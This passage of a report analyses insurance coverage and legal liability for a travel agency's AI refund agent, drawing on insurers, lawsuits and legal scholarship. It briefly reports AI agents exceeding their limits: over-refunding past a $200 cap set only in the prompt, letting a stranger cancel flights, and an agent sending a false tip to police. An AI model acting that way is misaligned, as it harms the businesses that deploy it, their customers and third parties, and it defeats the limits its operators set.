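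Insurers usually add an exclusion as an extra page at renewal. The agency's owner can check for one by looking for these form numbers or asking the broker.

### Cyber insurers' new wording

Cyber insurers have mostly tried to keep AI within their policies. A Reuters report of 27 August 2026, reprinted in Claims Journal as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), found that MSIG, QBE, Beazley and others were reviewing their wording. They were mostly clarifying how existing terms apply to AI rather than adding exclusions.

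QBE said its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover as new risks emerged. Rosanes (2026) reports in *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover* that the endorsement, an amendment to Beazley's cyber policy, addresses attackers' use of AI but leaves open questions about a client's own use.

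These clarifications would help the agency if a criminal used AI to break into its customer database, but they do little to help with the over-refunds, which involved no conventional cyber incident. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, told Reuters that cases are harder when there is no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. Armilla sells separate AI cover, so it benefits if buyers think cyber policies are inadequate, but the over-refunds are a good example of the gap he describes.

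Claims Journal also reports that some insurers are discussing two narrower exclusions. One would exclude losses that a single AI model or platform causes at many organisations. The other would exclude losses from an expensive decision by an agent that was working as designed, which some insurers may treat as a non-cyber event. Either could apply to the over-refunds.

A policy that covers AI may still limit the payment. Salangsang gives the example of a policy with $5 million in total cover but only $500,000 for an AI claim. The $500,000 would be enough for the agency's $400,000 loss, so the agency should worry first about whether the policy applies.

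### Policies written for AI

Several companies now sell insurance specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues collected details of these products from insurers' public materials, and caution that the contracts may cover less than those materials describe. The table lists the products closest to the agency's needs.

| Product | What the seller says it covers | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | A model that performs worse than the policyholder guaranteed to its customers | The policyholder has to offer a performance guarantee; available since 2018 |
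| Armilla | Liability for AI failures, including hallucinations | Up to $25 million; insurers in the Lloyd's market in London back it |
| AIUC | Liability for failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million; depends on an AIUC-1 audit |
| Testudo | AI liability, mainly for mid-sized firms | Lloyd's-backed; began underwriting in January 2026 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability for small businesses | Launched in March 2026 |

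A policy with "AI" in its name might not pay for the over-refunds either. Armilla's and AIUC's policies cover liability, so the owner would have to ask whether they also cover the agency's own losses. Trout and colleagues say businesses need cover for both.

Munich Re's arrangement could help the agency indirectly. Suppose the vendor guaranteed that no more than one refund in 1,000 would break a customer's limit, and promised to repay any losses above that. An insurer could back the guarantee, so that the agency didn't have to rely on a small vendor's ability to pay. But the vendor would first have to make a promise precise enough to measure, which few vendors do at present.

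Before selling cover, an insurer needs to know how much damage the agent could do. According to Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, the risk-modelling company CyberCube has identified three things insurers look at: the agent's permissions, any safeguards before high-impact actions, and the firm's ability to notice abnormal behaviour. At the travel agency, an insurer would ask whether the refund tool can pay any amount, what checks the payment first, and how soon anyone would notice a mistake.

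According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the San Francisco startup Harbor plans to go further than AIUC's quarterly tests by monitoring every agent a company runs, blocking bad actions before they happen and covering the remaining risk with its own money. But Harbor had just raised $10 million, less than half the coverage Armilla offers a single customer.

With live monitoring, the insurer would quickly see if a model update had made the agent more generous. Monitoring would also give another company access to travellers' conversations, including what they say about illness, so the agency would have to settle what the insurer could collect and keep. The owner would also need to know what happens to the cover if the monitoring software stops working.

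### Why the price is hard to set

An insurer can estimate the agency's expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of conversations by the violation rate and the average cost of a violation. If 300 clean test conversations show only that the rate is probably between 0 and 1 percent, and a violation costs $150 on average, the range is very wide:

```
lowest:  50,000 × 0.00 × $150 = $0
highest: 50,000 × 0.01 × $150 = $75,000
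```

The insurer also has to cover its own expenses, so it might expect to pay out only 60 cents of every dollar it collects. A price based on the highest figure would then be $125,000 a year, more than five times what the agency pays for the agent. With 3,000 clean conversations, the price would fall to $12,500, at least until the next model update.

Car insurers have millions of past claims that show what each kind of driver costs. Trout and colleagues argue that claims records will always lag behind AI agents, since the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. They recommend using test scores instead, which is sensible, but test scores don't measure what a failure costs. The $150 average loss is a guess, and one cancelled family holiday could cost as much as dozens of small refunds.

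Uncertainty about the quality of agents can also drive away an insurer's best customers. If an insurer charged every agency the same mid-range price, owners who knew their agents rarely made mistakes would decline to buy, while owners of error-prone agents would accept. Economists call this adverse selection. A survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, found a hint of it. Firms that had experienced serious AI incidents tended to be more interested in insurance, as did heavy users of generative AI, though the heavy users may simply have more to insure.

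If software enforced the refund limit, the part of the premium that covers excessive refunds would be much easier to set. The insurer could examine the few lines of code that enforce the limit and try to bypass them, instead of estimating how often a model exceeds a limit stated only in its instructions.

### When one update affects every policyholder

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because many customers' premiums can then pay for the losses of a few. If an insurer covers 1,000 agencies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $400,000 loss, the expected total loss is $4 million a year.

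Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agencies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $400,000. If the losses are independent, about ten agencies will make a claim in a typical year, and more than 20 will do so less than once in 500 years, so the insurer can plan for the claims. But if all the agencies use the same vendor and the only danger is a bad model update, the insurer may pay nothing for 99 years and then owe $400 million at once. The expected yearly loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer is likely to survive on its premiums only in the first.

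Real losses would fall between these extremes, since a bad update wouldn't harm every agency equally. Still, Trout and colleagues report that three model developers account for more than 80 percent of deployments. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* explains that one failure could also lead to claims under several kinds of policy. An insurer therefore can't protect itself just by selling a wider range of cover.

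One AI provider's error could cause losses for many insured businesses at once. Leung and colleagues regard this as the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI, and found no product that covers the combined losses across insurers' customers. According to Salangsang, an executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims from one such error.

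Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude risks of this kind that they can't yet insure, such as losses from failures of upstream model providers. This would protect the insurer but could leave the agency without cover for the most expensive mistake its agent is likely to make. The insurer and the agency might then dispute whether the June model had "failed", since it worked normally but gave more weight to the owner's hardship rule. For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest measures including catastrophe bonds and government support.

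### What incidents and lawsuits reveal

Insurers have little evidence about losses at firms like the agency. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits involving AI. Businesses that deploy AI barely appear in the study.

Losses caused by agents may not be rare, even if few appear in public records. An over-refund harms only the business that pays it, which has no reason to publicise the mistake. A customer who loses $600 is more likely to complain than to sue. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, cited by Rosanes, one in five insurance professionals said that their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. That figure doesn't show how large the losses were or how many involved agents, but it suggests that many losses are missing from public records.

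Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) describes a report by Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo that counted more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI from 2020 to 2025. The report concluded that firms deploying other companies' AI bear most of the risk. This does not necessarily contradict the study, because a firm can bear a risk for years before it leads to a lawsuit. Testudo also sells AI liability insurance, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. Patent and copyright claims, which a refund agent is unlikely to cause, made up 23 percent of the lawsuits.

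### What the owner writes on the application

A business can be left without cover after a loss if it gave a false answer on its insurance application. In *Travelers v. International Control Services*, filed in federal court in Illinois in 2022, the insurer Travelers sued an electronics manufacturer that had bought a cyber policy from it. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the authentication protected only the company's firewall, not its servers.

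Travelers asked the court to rescind the policy, which would cancel it as if it had never existed. The manufacturer agreed within about two months, so no judge decided whether its application answers were false. The case is therefore weak as a precedent, but it shows how an insurer can use those answers to seek rescission after a claim.

When an insurer rescinds a policy, it normally returns the premium and pays no claims, even those unrelated to the false answer. In many US states, an insurer can rescind over an honest mistake if the truth would have led it to refuse the risk or charge more. British law is milder about careless mistakes by businesses. If the insurer would have charged $10,000 instead of $5,000, it can generally reduce its payment to half the claim.

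Suppose the agency's application asks about financial controls, and the owner writes, "Our agent cannot refund above $200." Whether this is true depends on how the limit works:

| How the agency applies the limit | Is the answer true? |
|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt | No, because the agent can still call the refund tool for a larger amount |
| Software checks each payment separately | Not for a customer who receives two $150 refunds on one booking |
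| Software checks the total, but lets a manager approve more | Only if the answer mentions the exception |
| Software blocks every refund that takes the total above $200 | Yes, as long as nobody changes or bypasses the check |

An owner who relied on the vendor's brochure could give a false answer in good faith. The insurer would then have grounds to challenge the whole policy after a ransomware attack, even though the attack had nothing to do with refunds.

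A safer answer for an agency with only a prompt would be: "We instruct our agent not to refund more than $200 without a manager's approval. Software does not enforce this limit. We compare refunds with approvals every week." The insurer may then charge more or refuse to cover the agent. But the owner would learn this before a loss, and could still switch to a vendor whose software enforces the limit.

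The last sentence also has to be true. If the weekly comparison stops in March, the owner should correct the answer before renewal and check whether the policy requires notice sooner. The owner should also ask whether a model update counts as a change the agency has to report.

### Whether insurers can act as private regulators

An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Trout and colleagues cite two precedents. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity. Later, the Closed Claims Project used pooled malpractice data to develop better medical practice, which helped reduce deaths sharply while insurance became easier to obtain. Leung and colleagues cite Talesh's work on how cyber insurers became de facto regulators by turning disputed risks into underwriting standards.

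An insurer could offer the agency a lower premium if software enforces the refund limit. The discount would reward the precaution long before a court had to decide whether the owner was careless. If enough customers wanted the discount, vendors would also have a reason to build the feature.

The agency's insurer has no contract with the vendor. After paying a claim, it can usually take over the agency's right to sue the vendor, along with the limits on that right. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at $24,000, the insurer can recover at most $24,000 of a $400,000 loss. An insurer that covered the vendor would have more influence over it, and a single inspection could then benefit every agency on the platform.

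Insurers may also require the wrong precautions. According to Hinton, Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them (92 percent). Her company sells an alternative, and public reports are not a fair sample of all incidents. But the over-refunds fit her finding, because neither stronger passwords nor software patches would have stopped an authorised agent from refunding too much.

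Companies that sell AI insurance may have less at stake than they advertise. Leung and colleagues classify Armilla, AIUC and Testudo as managing general agents, firms that sell and underwrite policies on behalf of other insurers. Those insurers usually bear most of the losses, which weakens the argument by AIUC's founders that the company will certify AI agents strictly because it also insures them.

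For a small customer, excluding losses caused by the agent may also be cheaper than inspecting it. An insurer that collects a $5,000 premium can't spend much of it testing how the agent handles refund claims, and once it excludes AI losses, it has little reason to care how the agent behaves. An insurer that asks difficult questions can also lose customers to one that doesn't.

Even a careful insurer could make the agent less fair to customers in hardship. If the policy covered refunds paid by mistake but not refunds wrongly refused, the insurer would have a financial reason to prefer an agent that refuses too often.

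## Arguments over who should bear responsibility

Under standard contracts and ordinary insurance, the travel agency bears most of the losses its AI agent causes, even when a supplier was at fault. Lawyers, legislators and researchers disagree about whether it should. Some would hold the business that deploys an agent responsible for whatever the agent does. Others would hold its suppliers responsible, at least for faults only they can fix. Still others would divide responsibility according to what each company controlled.

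### The case for holding the deploying business responsible

The agency chose to let software handle refunds, and it saves a clerk's wages by doing so. It is also the only company the customer knows. If a stranger cancels a customer's flight, the customer shouldn't have to work out which of three companies made the mistake before claiming compensation.

Someone also has to be available to answer questions. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. The agency's owner is easy to find but may be unable to explain what the agent did.

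Ayres and Balkin (2024) support this position in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, where they argue for the legal principle that a business generally shouldn't owe people less care when it replaces a human agent with an AI agent. If the agency would be liable for a clerk who changed a booking without checking the customer's identity, it should be liable when software does the same. Otherwise, firms could reduce their liability by replacing staff with software.

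Many laws depend on what someone meant to do, which makes responsibility harder to assign because AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do. Ayres and Balkin would have courts use objective standards, either presuming that the agent intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions or asking whether the people who designed and used it took reasonable care. A customer rarely has to prove intent over a wrong refund, but intent could matter a lot if the agency's screening agent rejected older applicants.

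These arguments strongly support letting the customer claim from the agency. They give much less support for leaving the agency with the final loss, because it could compensate the customer and then recover the money from its vendor. Ayres and Balkin themselves would give every company in the supply chain a duty that depends on its role. A company that hosts a program for others would have to make it reasonably safe for ordinary use, and a warning wouldn't excuse careless design.

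### The case for holding the supplier responsible

If a vendor's software ignores a $200 limit that the owner entered, making the owner liable won't repair the software, but the vendor can find the fault and fix it once for all its customers. Liability also gives a company a financial reason to test its product before release, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains.

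The view that AI developers should bear responsibility has supporters who agree on little else. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI's creators liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, wants accountability to fall on "the AI companies themselves" (*New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*). The policy writer Dean Ball questions whether small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks (Hyperdimensional, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*).

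Some people favour strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner must pay for any injuries it causes. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. For example, a developer that had to pay for every mistake by a travel agency's AI agent might well prefer to sell travel itself.

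Making the supplier pay for everything would also give the owner less reason to be careful. An owner could write "Be generous with refunds" and leave the supplier to pay for the refunds that followed.

### Dividing responsibility by control

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) proposes allocating liability among the companies involved according to how well each could have prevented the harm and what resources each has to remedy it. A company's ability to prevent harm depends on what it knew, such as the results of safety tests, and whether it could change the agent's design or operation. If the software ignores the agency's refund limit, both criteria will usually favour holding the vendor liable.

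The criteria can also favour different companies. A small vendor may control the refund software but have almost no money, while the model developer has billions of dollars but has never seen the $200 limit. Kolt gives no formula for weighing control against resources. Holding the developer responsible only because it can pay would do little to improve the refund software.

Legislators have also begun to divide responsibility. Colorado will have courts split it by fault in some discrimination cases. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced a federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. Hawley compared them to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker (Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). The bill covers deployers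 as well as developers, with separate sections on each group's liability and another on unconscionable limits on liability (the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*).

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to place the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Unlike Learned Hand's formula, which tests whether one business should have taken a precaution, Calabresi's test compares everyone who could have taken it.

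Suppose an agent without a spending limit causes expected losses of $3,000 a year at each business that uses it, and a limit would cut them to $200. The vendor can build the limit for $50 a customer per year. A customer acting alone would have to hire a programmer, at $8,000 a year. The total yearly cost depends on who builds the limit and who chooses the amount:

| Arrangement | Cost of the limit | Remaining losses | Other costs | Total |
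|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds a limit | $0 | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| The customer builds it alone | $8,000 | $200 | $0 | $8,200 |
| The vendor builds it and guesses the amount | $50 | $200 | $4,000 | $4,250 |
| The vendor builds it and the customer sets the amount | $50 | $200 | $0 | $250 |

If customers bear the losses and have to act alone, they won't build the limit, because they would be spending $8,000 to save $2,800. A vendor that bears the losses has an obvious reason to spend $50 on it.

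But only the customer knows what the limit should be. The agency, for example, can supply the right number in a minute. In the third row, the vendor sets a $50 limit for everyone, which sends 4,000 legitimate refunds a year to a manager for approval. At two minutes each and $30 an hour, the approvals cost the customer $4,000, more than the limit saves. A limit of $5,000 would stop very few mistakes.

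The cheapest arrangement therefore makes the customer responsible for the content of the rule and the vendor responsible for enforcing it. If the agency's owner types 2,000 instead of 200, the agency should bear the loss. If the owner types 200 and the software pays $900, the vendor should bear it. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later restated the test as a question of who is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. This helps explain the split, because the agency is better at the comparison and the vendor is better placed to act.

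Which company is liable may not matter for a feature the owner can see on a price list, because the companies can bargain over it. If the agency bears the losses, it can pay the vendor, say, $100 for a limit that costs $50 to build, and both will gain. Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that such bargaining leads to the efficient result when bargaining costs nothing. It works badly for a hidden fault, such as software that fails to add up split refunds, because the owner doesn't know there is anything to bargain over.

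Bargaining also leaves out people who aren't party to the contract. The law professor Gabriel Weil observes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that AI developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. The agency and its vendor might both be content with an agent that occasionally lets a stranger cancel a traveller's flight.

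### Where the division breaks down

The hardship rule is too vague for the owner to enter as a number or for the vendor to enforce exactly. If the vendor were liable for every unfair refusal, it might stop its agents from handling hardship cases at all. If the agency were liable, it could send those cases to a manager, which is probably the cheapest precaution. This is a reason to hold the agency liable under most vague rules, unless the vendor's software loses the cases on their way to the manager.

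Even with an exact rule, the cause of a $900 refund may be unclear. If an engineer needs ten hours at $200 an hour to find it, the investigation will cost more than twice the refund. Under a simple rule, such as making the vendor pay unless its log shows that the limit worked, the wrong company will sometimes pay, but this may still cost less than investigating.

A firm that can't pay for the harm it causes also has too little reason to be careful, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the agency has $50,000 in assets, and its agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing travellers $400,000 in losses. A $1,000 precaution that removed this risk would be worth buying, because the expected harm is $4,000 a year. But the agency can lose only $50,000, so its expected loss is $500 a year, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

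Kolt's second criterion, which companies have the resources to pay, partly addresses this. But some harms are too large for any company to pay for. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. A travel agency's agent is unlikely to cause harm on that scale.

### The problem of many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued more generally that when many people contribute to a computer system, it can be hard to hold any of them accountable for the harm it causes. She called this the problem of many hands, a term that Kolt traces to Dennis Thompson's 1980 work on public officials.

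One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also left out physical safety devices used in earlier models, tested the machine poorly and responded slowly to reports of injuries. It took several of these failures together to cause the harm, so each contributor could blame another.

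After a wrong refund, the developer could say that the vendor's instructions confused the model, the vendor could blame the owner's wording, and the owner could blame a model update. All three could be right, but sharing responsibility would not mean that nobody is responsible.

Companies may even benefit from the confusion. Kolt cites Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues, who suggest that firms may deliberately introduce the problem of many hands into AI supply chains. It would be difficult to prove that an agent vendor had done this, because there are good commercial reasons to buy a model from another company. Whether or not it was deliberate, a customer has the same difficulty finding the cause of a loss.

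### Is the agency a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applied the idea to people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming them protects the reputation of the system and the company that made it.

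Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the indicator on the operators' panel showed only whether the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the blame nonetheless fell on the operators. The travel agency's owner is in a similar position if the settings page shows a $200 limit that the software isn't applying. Customers will blame the agency, and the vendor's terms may make the agency responsible for the agent's output.

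The comparison is poor in other respects. The nuclear plant's operators were employees who had to work with equipment other people had chosen, whereas the agency's owner chose the agent, profits from it and can switch it off.

The agency's manager fits Elish's description better. The owner might blame the manager for an unfair ranking that the manager never had time to check. Kolt cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on why it is circular to rely on people to monitor systems meant to outperform them. A small business can therefore be a crumple zone, taking blame that belongs to its vendor, and can also shift its own blame onto its staff.

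### What agency law can contribute

Agency law often makes a principal liable for what an agent does on the principal's behalf. But according to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, a computer program cannot currently be an agent in the legal sense. Kolt, like Ayres and Balkin, therefore uses agency law mainly for comparison.

One useful rule makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising their agents. When a firm hires a clerk, it does all three. When a travel agency uses an AI agent, it selects and supervises the product, but the vendor and developer do most of the training. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes earlier work by Anat Lior on the difficulty of identifying an AI agent's principal at all.

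Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who objects to the comparison with human principals and agents because principals aren't liable when agents exceed their actual or apparent authority. Kolt also cites a worry that liability based on control would reward firms for controlling their agents less. Ayres and Balkin's approach largely avoids these problems, because a firm could be liable for failing to supervise its agent.

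Their approach still relies on what was reasonably foreseeable, and Kolt doubts whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, also objects to judging AI agents as if they were people. Future agents may copy themselves or talk to hundreds of people at once, and a court would struggle to decide whether a human would have broken the law by doing something no human could do. This objection is weak for an agent that handles refunds, because human clerks used to do the same job.

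In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Like Ayres and Balkin, they want the law to hold people and companies responsible without making the agent a legal person.

### Should a firm use an agent it can't check?

One objection to all the arguments in the agency's favour is that its owner chose to use an AI agent. On this view, if the agency can't tell whether its refund limit works, it shouldn't let the agent issue refunds, and its ignorance is no excuse when something goes wrong.

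The usual reply is that firms constantly rely on people and machines they can't fully inspect. An owner can't read a clerk's mind or examine the software in a card terminal. Kolt quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that a principal can never completely check an agent's performance, because the principal chose the agent for specialised knowledge. A rule against using anything the firm couldn't verify would also favour large companies, which can afford engineers.

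But firms have other reasons to trust clerks and machines. A clerk who ignores the refund limit may lose their job, but Kolt notes that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so penalties may not deter them. Card terminals have to meet technical standards before shops can use them. Someone usually notices a clerk's misunderstanding after a few refunds, while an agent can repeat the same mistake with a thousand customers.

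The objection therefore applies to some powers but not others. The owner doesn't need to understand the model to try a $900 refund on a test booking, or to compare each week's payments with approvals. If the agency can do neither, it can still let the agent answer questions and prepare refunds for a person to send, so it has little excuse for giving the agent unlimited access to its bank account.

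How much reliance is reasonable also changes with the technology. Ayres and Balkin wrote in 2024 that users couldn't yet reasonably rely on language models' factual claims without checking them, but might be able to once errors became rare. The same reasoning would strengthen the agency's defence as agents improve, though only for the kinds of rules that agents reliably follow.

### The US turn to liability

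In autumn 2026, the Trump administration made liability central to its AI safety policy. According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Anthropic had just revealed that one of its agents had sent a false tip to the police.

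The policy left open whether the developer or the business using the agent should pay. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said the law hadn't settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do. The main US hacking law also requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

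Members of Congress have proposed different ways to assign liability. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act focuses on developers and would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft might help an injured traveller more than the agency, which is the vendor's customer.

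Others think it is too early to rely on the courts. Kevin Frazier says that standards of conduct for AI are still forming and that differing state liability rules would hurt smaller developers, and he supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Weil (2025) disputes his argument in *The Case for AI Liability*, replying that a moratorium would replace emerging forms of accountability with a regulatory vacuum. In the meantime, losses would stay with whoever suffered them.

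The administration soon softened its approach. On 12 November, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents (Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). There is a good case for this, because a company that expects punishment may not disclose a fault its customers need to know about. The advice concerned action by regulators, so it wouldn't in itself prevent private lawsuits. It also would do little to help the travel agency, because a vendor is unlikely to treat a thousand wrong refunds as a critical cyber incident.
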